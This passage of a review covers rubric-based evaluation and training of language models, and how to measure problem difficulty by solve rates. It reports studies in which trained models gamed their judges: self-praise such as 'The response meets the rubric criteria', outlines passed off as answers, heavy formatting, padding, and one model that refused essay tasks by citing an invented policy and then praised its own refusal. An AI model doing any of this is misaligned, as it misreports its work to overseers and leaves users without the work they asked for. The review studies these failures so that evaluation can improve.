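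The experts found subjective wording in 86.7% of the model-written rubrics and 52.6% of the human-written ones. They found bundled criteria in 60.0% and 26.3%, respectively. They judged 13.3% of the model-written rubrics hackable and none of the human-written ones. Human-written rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid (63.2% against 20.0%) and more often lacked a necessary criterion (47.4% against 36.7%).

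The human and model-written rubrics came from different collections with different tasks, so the tasks may account for part of the difference. The groups also seem to have been small, since the percentages are consistent with groups of 19 and 30 rubrics. If those were the sizes, the 13.3% represents four hackable rubrics.

The result on rigidity also conflicts with *RubricBench*, where 13.7% of model-written criteria were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues had several people check every human rubric and remove inessential criteria, which may explain why the human-written criteria were less rigid. Qi and colleagues also group rubrics that mark the wrong task together with rubrics that are too strict, and their experts agreed less often on this category than on any other.

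Having a model check the rubric offers little protection against the hackable type. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose 50 further rubrics and compared the results with the experts' labels. The score combines how many faults a model finds with how often its diagnoses are right, and 1 is perfect. For subjective wording, the models scored up to 0.925. For hackable rubrics, both scored 0 because neither correctly identified any, even when each model diagnosed every rubric five times and the majority answer was used. The test set may have contained only a few hackable rubrics.

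The number of faults in a rubric is also a weak predictor of the verdicts it will produce. Judges disagreed with people more when rubrics had more faults, but the correlation was only 0.16. One hackable criterion with a large weight can do more damage than several harmless repetitions.

### When the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict

A verdict should depend on both the criterion and the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict a verdict from the criterion alone. They used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge answers from four other models. They then trained a program to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria, without showing it any conversations or answers.

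The program predicted the judge's verdicts on criteria it had not seen in training with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. This figure is the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so guessing would give 0.5. The program also did better than chance on a separate set of rubrics for research reports. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as not met.

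The result alone does not show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher could often guess from an exam question alone whether a weak student would get it right. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answer while keeping the criterion the same. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer that should meet it and one that should not, and the researchers checked that the contrast was clear.

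The judge gave the correct verdict on both answers in 37.7% of cases and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. In the remaining 44.4%, it gave both answers the same verdict. Random verdicts would be right on both answers 25% of the time and wrong on both 25% of the time, so this judge's verdicts depended on the answers, but only weakly.

In another test, they reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict changed as they expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These figures are harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions emergency care meets neither "advises the patient to seek emergency care" nor "advises the patient against emergency care".

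Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and a stronger judge would probably do better. Physicians wrote the medical criteria, so the problem is not specific to model-written rubrics. But a developer who uses a cheap judge with a long rubric may partly be measuring the wording of the criteria.

Small changes to a rubric's wording can make a judge less accurate, even if the meaning seems to stay the same. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes natural-looking edits that preserved a rubric's criteria but reduced a judge's accuracy on target tasks by 27.9% in the worst case. The edits passed standard validation because the judge's performance on the benchmark as a whole held up. Models trained on the judge's preferences then acquired the same bias.

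### Surface credit from human markers

Human judges will also reward surface features if the rubric gives those features most of the weight. Another version of RIFT lists this fault as a separate type, miscalibrated weighting. In its example, a memo earns 5 points for the correct filename and 1 point for the right recommendation.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays, and four models, including GPT-4o, wrote the other 24. The markers used a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria.

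The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Correct spelling and related conventions accounted for 4.72 points of the gap and a suitably formal style for 3.47, together 44.7% of it. The models received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for style in 70.

The students scored 3.06 points higher than the models for creative content, 0.75 higher for creative expression and 1.18 higher for natural Korean phrasing. These advantages had little effect on the total score. The readers agreed much less about these qualities than about the total, so a rubric that gave these qualities more weight would have produced less consistent scores.

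The rubric favoured form, giving 50 of its 100 points to expression, although 20 of the 100 were for creativity, including creativity in expression. The official Korean framework that the readers consulted gives expression only 10 of 45 points.

Correct spelling is a merit in a school essay, and the models would still have led by about 10 points without the two formal criteria. Some of that lead came from substance, such as providing enough evidence. The gap was almost 25 points for primary-school essays and less than nine for high-school essays, though there were only two student essays at each level.

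The readers had helped design the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models. While marking, they also guessed who had written each essay, which could have influenced their scores. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether models write better than students. It does show that a total score can hide why one group leads, and that surface features can earn many of the points even when people do the marking.

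### What human rubrics cost, and where they fail

Developers use models to write rubrics partly because good rubrics are hard to write. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) describe writing criteria for individual questions as tedious and mentally demanding even for experts, who have to decide how detailed to be and how to balance accuracy against safety. HealthBench needed 262 physicians, and *RubricBench* needed two annotators and a senior reviewer for every instruction.

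Dhole and Agichtein found that judges were better at telling good medical answers from bad ones when the criteria were specific to the question. Writing one general rubric for every question takes less work, but the judges often marked general criteria as met for both answers, which produced ties. A criterion such as "has an elegant solution" is general in the same way, because it could apply to any mathematics problem. When Dhole and Agichtein had a small model write specific rubrics without examples, its rubrics were a poor match for the physicians' rubrics.

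Even experts can write criteria that are difficult to score. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models check HealthBench Professional for the faults RIFT lists. The test has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations. By majority vote, the models judged 55.9% of the criteria misaligned or rigid, 20.6% ungrounded, 16.4% subjective and 11.3% bundled. They also found that 89.1% of the conversations were missing a criterion.

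These rates are uncertain because the models disagreed widely and no physicians checked their diagnoses. The share of rubrics diagnosed as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, depending on the model. This is further evidence that models cannot yet reliably identify rubrics that reward padding and empty claims.

Dixit and Hosseini have firmer evidence about bundled criteria, because they measured their effect on scores. If a criterion offers 6 points for including "at least one of" three pieces of advice, an answer with only one of them gets all 6. If the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. If the original criterion requires "all of" the three, that answer gets 0 points before the split and 2 after it.

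They split the bundled criteria this way and had the same judges mark the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the judge and the answers. Splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points in the configuration they report. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, it is unlikely that the judge had simply become stricter or more lenient between rounds.

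However, the ranking of six models did not change. Splitting every bundled criterion lowered the models' scores on the whole test by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, because many conversations had no bundled criteria and the two effects partly cancelled out. This fault therefore matters more for checking whether a model passes a fixed standard than for comparing models.

The physicians may also have intended the original scoring. If any one of three pieces of advice would keep a patient safe, an answer that gives one of them deserves full credit, and splitting the criterion would make the rubric worse.

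## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

A careless judge or a faulty criterion produces wrong scores in an evaluation, but in training it also changes the model, because whatever earned the extra credit becomes more common in later answers. Training on rubric scores can improve a model's answers, especially with a strong judge. But models have also learned to gain credit through long lists, formatting and praise of their own answers, sometimes while those answers got worse.

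Models are usually trained against a rubric by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, without seeing the rubric. A judge marks each answer against the rubric and combines the verdicts into a score, with a formula like the one given earlier. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers that scored above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats over thousands of questions.

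Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It calculates how strongly to reinforce answer $i$ from its score $r_i$ and the scores of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.50 and the eighth, which ends with a boast, scores 0.51. The eighth answer's $A$ is about 2.5, and it would be the same if the boast had raised the score to 0.90, because dividing by the spread cancels the size of the gap. A change in wording that barely moves a judge's score can therefore have a large effect in training. Real answers also differ in other ways, which would weaken the effect.

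Training needs thousands of rubrics, so models often write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and a reference answer, and prompts it to write essential, important and optional criteria, as well as common pitfalls. The prompt describes the optional criteria as covering "nice-to-have style or extra depth", so a training rubric may reward depth without defining it.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

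Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They did this twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also marked some of the answers, but its marks did not affect the training.

A rising score could mean that the model was improving or that the judge was making more errors in its favour. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers every 25 training steps. They listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

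$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credit that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credit}}$$

If the model gains credit worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
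| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Results on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, followed the same pattern as the panel's scores. The medical model trained with GPT-4o mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and kept almost all of its gain. Training against a rubric improved the answers, and a better judge made the gains larger and more lasting.

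The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the model's total score was unearned. The rate can also rise when real improvements become rare, even if the judge errs no more often. However, it is conservative in excluding credit that only two of the three panel members reject. On a separate set of answers, the panel's verdicts were reasonably close to those of medical and science experts.

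The problem also appeared in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions, again with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rate rose by about the same 25 points. They ran each set-up only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

They also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and compared the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. As a model learns what rubrics reward, the two probabilities should move closer together. This measure had correlations of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score gave no reason to stop training.

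In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical questions when the model could see the rubric. After training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already write much of what the criteria required before training, but training against a weak judge only partly taught it to do so without seeing them.

### Three kinds of judge error

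To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The last column of the table below gives invented examples from mathematics.

| Error | Share of cases | Example from the training runs | Invented example |
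|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion required at least three explained items, and the judge accepted several without checking the explanations | "Gives a short solution and proves it" is marked as met by a solution with no proof |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer made a recommendation but did not explain why it was necessary | "Explains why the obvious method fails" is marked as met by the words "the obvious method fails" |
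| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim | "Uses a theorem about prime numbers" is marked as met by a mention of primes |

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. The kinds overlap, since a missing explanation could count as either of the first two. All three kinds would help an author who claims that a problem is deep, because the judge gives credit for words that resemble the required content.

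### When the judge applies the rubric well

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model's on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

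| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is an imbalance in the criteria. Presence-based criteria, which give credit for what a text contains, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which take credit away for errors or unwanted features, carried only 8.6%. Listing facts that a good medical answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong, padded or off the point.

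Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add such advice to almost any medical answer. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were usually longer and contained somewhat more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The longer answers apparently contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

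This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on a more balanced rubric to test whether the imbalance caused the decline. They also told the judges without a rubric to count false claims and to mark down a long list that contained several errors. Those instructions may explain some of the preference for the original model, and no people compared the answers.

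The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that absence-based criteria carry more weight in HealthBench, at 22.5%. But the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their weighting cannot have influenced its answers.

### Paying a model to praise itself

An experiment with a hidden bonus for self-praise comes closest to testing what happens when a judge rewards claims of depth. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a test environment that adds a single known weakness to the reward. A real judge may have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting.

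It uses two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One marks the answer against the rubric and gives it a clean score between 0 and 1. The other checks only whether the answer praises itself, and returns 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The training reward is

$$\text{reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\times\text{self-praise}$$

An answer with a clean score of 0.6 therefore earns 1.1 if it includes self-praise, which is more than a perfect answer earns without it. The model receives only the total, but the experimenters can track the clean score and the self-praise bonus separately.

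They trained Qwen3-4B this way on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. They counted reward hacking as starting once the bonus had pushed the reward clearly above the clean score and self-praise had become common among the highest-scoring answers. This happened at step 478 on the instruction tasks and step 460 on HealthBench.

Bonuses for other features usually took effect much earlier than the bonus for self-praise. A bonus for particular words took effect at steps 116 and 91, and one for a friendly closing tone took effect at step 68 on HealthBench. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the delay, since Qwen3-4B praised itself in 95% of trials when asked to.

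Wang, Hao and colleagues found a more likely explanation in the first 60 steps. The odds that an answer praised itself were then about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones, so the ordinary reward worked against self-praise. Features associated with success, or unrelated to it, took hold sooner. This pattern rests on only six runs, but it suggests that a short trial can be misleading. A developer who stopped either self-praise run at step 400 would have seen little sign of trouble.

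The next table compares the model before training, after training without the bonus, and after training with it. IFBench tests instruction following, and programs can check its answers. Arena-Hard and WritingBench are general tests that rely on judges.

| Training tasks | Test | Before training | Trained without bonus | Trained with self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | IFBench | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
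| Instructions | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instructions | WritingBench | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| HealthBench | HealthBench | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| HealthBench | WritingBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The model trained with the self-praise bonus ended up worse at the skill it was supposed to learn than it had been before training. Self-praise also damaged that skill more than any other bonus did. After the instruction tasks, though, the model trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without it. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores for some of the learned habits. But the Arena-Hard score fell after the HealthBench training, so self-praise did not reliably help.

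The experiment shows how a model responds when self-praise is always rewarded, but not how often an ordinary judge rewards it. The 0.5 bonus is also far larger than most of the wording effects described earlier. In runs with two of the other biases, a smaller bonus of 0.3 delayed the behaviour but did not prevent it.

### Self-praise without a planted bonus

Similar behaviour appeared in an ordinary training run in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared ways to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In one version, the model first learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

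After 600 training steps, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers as containing claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric. One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model described what a derivation would contain, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which gave actual formulas, received 0.648.

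Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge re-mark the flagged answers, this time requiring it to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score over all the answers dropped from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge therefore withdrew more than half of the original credit when it had to find evidence.

The inflated scores also weakened the training. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers received full marks. Subtracting the group's average from each score then left every answer at zero, so for these questions the rubric score could not favour an answer with a real derivation over an answer with only the promise of one.

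The problem was much less common with the other method of preparation, in which the model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's predictions of each next word. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the model trained to imitate complete answers picked up claims of compliance from them, and that reinforcement learning then amplified those claims.

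Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not solve the problem. In a separate run, the larger model still had the rubric but was told only to write a complete answer based on it. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote notes such as "Provide a quantitative example" and still got full marks. By step 896, a rule for spotting such outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and stricter marking lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate advice, so not every flagged answer was faulty.

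Reports suggest that self-praise also occurred in other projects. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow complex instructions, using rubrics as the reward. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the models began to add long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. In response, He, Li and colleagues added criteria against reward hacking, and their complete method raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 percentage points on a test with human-written rubrics. Wang, Hao and colleagues also list *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) among projects that had problems such as self-praise, flattery and excessive length. Neither account gives the frequency of self-praise.

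### Headings, bullet points and wrong answers

Formatting can have a similar effect even when the judge has the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in only one of the 16 training runs it compared, which covered four models and four mixtures of rewards. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o marking its answers. After about 400 steps, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95% according to GPT-4o.

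Su checked whether 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training contained the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the 150 answers correct, but only 6.7% passed this check. About 85% of the answers GPT-4o marked correct failed it. Su does not explain why GPT-4o's figure is so much lower here than on the training curve, but both figures are far above the share of answers that passed the check.

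The trained model had adopted a distinctive style, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections called "Key context" that often contained invented information. GPT-4o's marking was consistent, with the total varying by less than one percentage point on average when it marked the same answers five times.

To test whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing the content. The original Qwen3-4B's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the score of a version trained only on mathematics rose from 3.3% to 14.7%. This is good evidence that the judge favoured the formatting, unless GPT-4o also corrected some answers. Counting reference answers again after the rewriting would have shown whether it had.

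Su later switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and did not see the problem again in many further runs. The change may have helped, but the old prompt had also caused no visible trouble in 15 of 16 runs.

### Which weakness does a model exploit?

Su's result raises the question of why one run went wrong when similar ones did not. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple answer. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded uses per training step the trick's exposure:

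$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times a$$

A trick is rewarded $Npa$ times per step on average, where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of answers that use the trick and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. A boast that appears in 4% of them and works half the time is rewarded about five times per step. One that always works but appears in only 1% is rewarded two or three times, so the first should spread sooner.

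Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 known tricks, such as answering with a single bracket or an empty opening phrase. They planted the tricks in a small model at different rates, then trained it on mathematics problems against seven judges. A trick took hold in 12 of the main runs. The first trick to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest acceptance rate in only six, so someone who tested only the judge would have predicted the wrong trick in the other six.

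The model rarely used the tricks on its own. They appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers before planting, and none became established within 300 steps in runs without planting. This fits Wang, Shi and colleagues' explanation for self-praise, because imitating another model's answers could have introduced claims that the smaller model would rarely have made by itself.

The model also learned tricks only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. An answer that uses the trick is often the only one in its group to earn a reward on such a problem, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues calculate that it gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as it would on an easy problem, where most of the other answers also succeed. They did not test rubrics or claims of quality. If the same holds for those, training a model to write deep problems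 would be especially risky, because honest attempts would seldom succeed.

### Would a judge that reasons first do better?

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might be harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with ones that score immediately. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores for answers to a wide range of requests. They then trained other models against these smaller judges and had the reference judge score the results.

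When judges scored immediately, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score from their own judge while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Liu and colleagues also gave a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each request. This raised its agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but models trained against the smaller judge still learned to exploit it.

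When the judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from both the training judge and the reference judge rose, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the trained models were gaming the judges. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note saying that the response had correctly refused the task and given a clear reason, and quoted the invented policy. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy.

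The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the judge kept giving it high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard by comparing two answers. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put the small model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3, two far more capable models. Models trained from two other starting points did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result depended partly on the starting model.

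Models trained against judges that reasoned only briefly were more likely to lose the reference judge's approval, so the judges' reasoning did make a difference. But that approval was not a sign of quality, because a second and even a third judge gave high scores to refusals. The reference judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so a panel from several developers might have disagreed. A person could have seen from only a few of the answers that they contained no essay. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, several stronger models and a benchmark with physicians' criteria supported the conclusion that a better judge had helped.

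## How can difficulty be measured by solving instead of judging?

A judge can award marks for work that nobody did, as the training experiments showed. To measure difficulty, a developer can instead give the problem to solvers and count how often they succeed. A few attempts at each problem in the invented example would have reversed the rubric's ranking. But counting successes doesn't explain why solvers fail, and a broken problem can look like a very hard one.

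### Counting successes

If solvers succeed in 2 of 20 attempts, the measured solve rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 30%. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to about 7% to 15%. Even a problem with no successes in 20 attempts could have a true solve rate of up to about 16%.

The measured difficulty also depends on which models make the attempts. Twenty attempts by one model show how hard the problem is for that model, while one attempt by each of 20 models shows how hard it is for the group.

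In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B write problems on topics where it seemed weak, then tested it on ten sets of 20. It solved 45% of the hardest set, which covered remainders and divisibility, and 77% of MATH, an established benchmark. The interval around 45% runs from about 26% to 66%, below 77%, so that set probably was harder, although picking the lowest of ten results exaggerates the gap. Llama solved 90% of one other set and 95% of another, a difference of one problem.

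Even a model's rough attempts at answering a question can be a better measure of its difficulty than the model's rating of it. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, built BenchMaker, which uses a model to write test questions and control their difficulty. They took the average error rate of 21 models as each question's real difficulty. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the language questions it wrote correlated at only 0.089 with that measure. When it answered each question several times instead, its failure rate correlated at 0.415. Wrong answer keys may account for some of the higher correlation, because they make a question look hard for every solver.

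### Allowing for who tried

A solve rate of 50% means one thing if the solvers are schoolchildren and another if they are professional mathematicians. The Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, separates the solver from the problem. It uses the same curve that Zhou and colleagues applied to each of ADeLe's scales, but with a single ability $s$ and a single difficulty $d$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

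A solver with ability 1 has about a 27% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 2, because $1/(1+e)\approx 0.27$. A solver with ability 3 has a 73% chance.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so researchers fix one value, such as one model's ability, and measure the others relative to it. A problem that no model solves would get an infinite difficulty, so researchers usually add a small penalty for extreme values, and the estimate for such a problem depends partly on that penalty.

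The model also assumes that one number can describe a solver's ability. If one solver is strong in algebra and another in geometry, the same problem can be easy for the first and hard for the second.

### Models that write problems for one another

In 1535 the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) staged a similar contest among 19 models. Each model wrote 30 problems across six areas of mathematics and revised them to make them harder. Every other model then tried to solve them, and a Rasch model estimated each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together.

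Of the 559 problems that passed a validity check, 39% were solved by every other model, although the models that wrote them had been told to make them difficult. A model's skill at solving problems was a poor guide to its skill at writing them. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh at solving and last at writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first at writing, and the other models solved 62.9% of its problems on average.

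Two problems written by GPT-5.2 show that a problem's appearance can be misleading. One asks about a mapping torus, an object from advanced topology, and is full of technical terms. Seventeen of the 19 models solved it. The other asks how many ways the corners of a 12-sided polygon can be coloured under a few conditions, and only 11 models solved it. Xu and colleagues explain that the topology problem is fairly routine once a solver recognises the right method, while the colouring problem has no obvious method. They chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often technical language misleads.

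Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, propose a similar contest for questions that people can no longer check from start to finish. Their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, works in three steps:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. If another model shows that the answer is wrong or the question is badly posed, the question is dropped.
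2. A second model answers the question. The author must accept the answer or point to a specific fault in it.
3. A panel of other models votes on the alleged fault. If the vote is not unanimous, a person settles that one point.

The scoring formula extends the Rasch model. The chance of an acceptable answer depends on

$$\beta_b-\alpha_a-\delta_{a,i}$$

where $\beta_b$ is the answering model's strength, $\alpha_a$ is the typical difficulty of the author's questions and $\delta_{a,i}$ is how far this question differs from that.

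Eight models each had up to five tries to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The four strongest succeeded in every area, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. People had to settle just 61 disputes in the main experiment. When the eight models judged the same disputes, each agreed with the human verdicts in 87% to 93% of cases. Even GPT-3.5, which could rarely write a valid question, could usually tell whether a specific objection was right.

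An answer counts as correct if nobody proves a fault in it, so a wrong answer can pass. An author that overlooks errors will therefore make its own questions look easier than they are. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the author's score reflects both the difficulty of its questions and its skill at finding faults.

### Disagreement as a substitute for an answer key

To calculate a solve rate, someone has to know which answers are right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QueST*, estimate the difficulty of programming problems without that knowledge. They have GPT-4o write several solutions and a set of test inputs, run every solution on every input, and measure how much the outputs differ:

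$$\delta=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f_t}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of solutions, $T$ is the number of inputs and $f_t$ is the number of solutions that give the most common output on input $t$. If five of eight solutions agree on every input, $\delta$ is 3/8, or 0.375.

To test the measure, they generated 50,000 problems, selected 3,000 in each of five ways, and trained a model on each selection. The table shows how the models scored on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

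| Problems selected | Score |
|---|---|
| Most disagreement | 39.28 |
| Longest solutions | 38.35 |
| Medium disagreement | 36.35 |
| Random | 36.29 |
| Least disagreement | 32.37 |

Disagreement therefore helped identify useful training problems. This is indirect evidence about difficulty, because a problem can be hard without being very useful for training.

This measure can understate or overstate difficulty. A problem looks easy if every solver makes the same mistake, since they all agree on the wrong answer, and it looks hard if ambiguous wording leads competent solvers to disagree. Hu and colleagues drop problems if more than half of the test runs produce no output, but that filter catches broken programs, not ambiguous wording.

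In a later experiment they also used the most common output as the answer key, which adds the risk that the key is wrong. R-Zero, an earlier system that trains a model on its own questions, also takes its keys from majority answers. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that the accuracy of those keys fell from 79% to 63% as training went on.

### When nobody solves it

Every solver may fail a problem because it requires a new idea, or because it is ambiguous, is impossible or has the wrong answer key. Marro and colleagues point out that telling these cases apart usually means solving the problem, or coming close.

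Selecting the hardest problems makes this worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems are broken and another 50 are sound but too hard for every solver. Only 5% of the collection is broken, but if a developer keeps only the unsolved problems, half of those will be broken.

A wrong answer key can make an ordinary problem look almost impossible. Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem about counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98. Of the 19 models, 16 answered correctly and would have been marked wrong under the original key.

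BenchMaker's results suggest that wrong answer keys are common enough to distort a benchmark's measured difficulty. After Yuan and colleagues added two methods of correcting the answers to its mathematics questions, the 21 models' error rate on the hardest ones fell from 54.8% to 43.4%, so part of the original difficulty had probably come from wrong keys. They then had the generator write harder questions, using its hardest ones so far as examples and following strategies such as requiring more steps. The error rate rose to 65.0%, about the same as on the hardest questions in MATH.

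A manual review of 80 finished questions still found three with wrong answers and three with confusing wording. A judge flagged five of the 80, and the manual review had flagged only three of those five.

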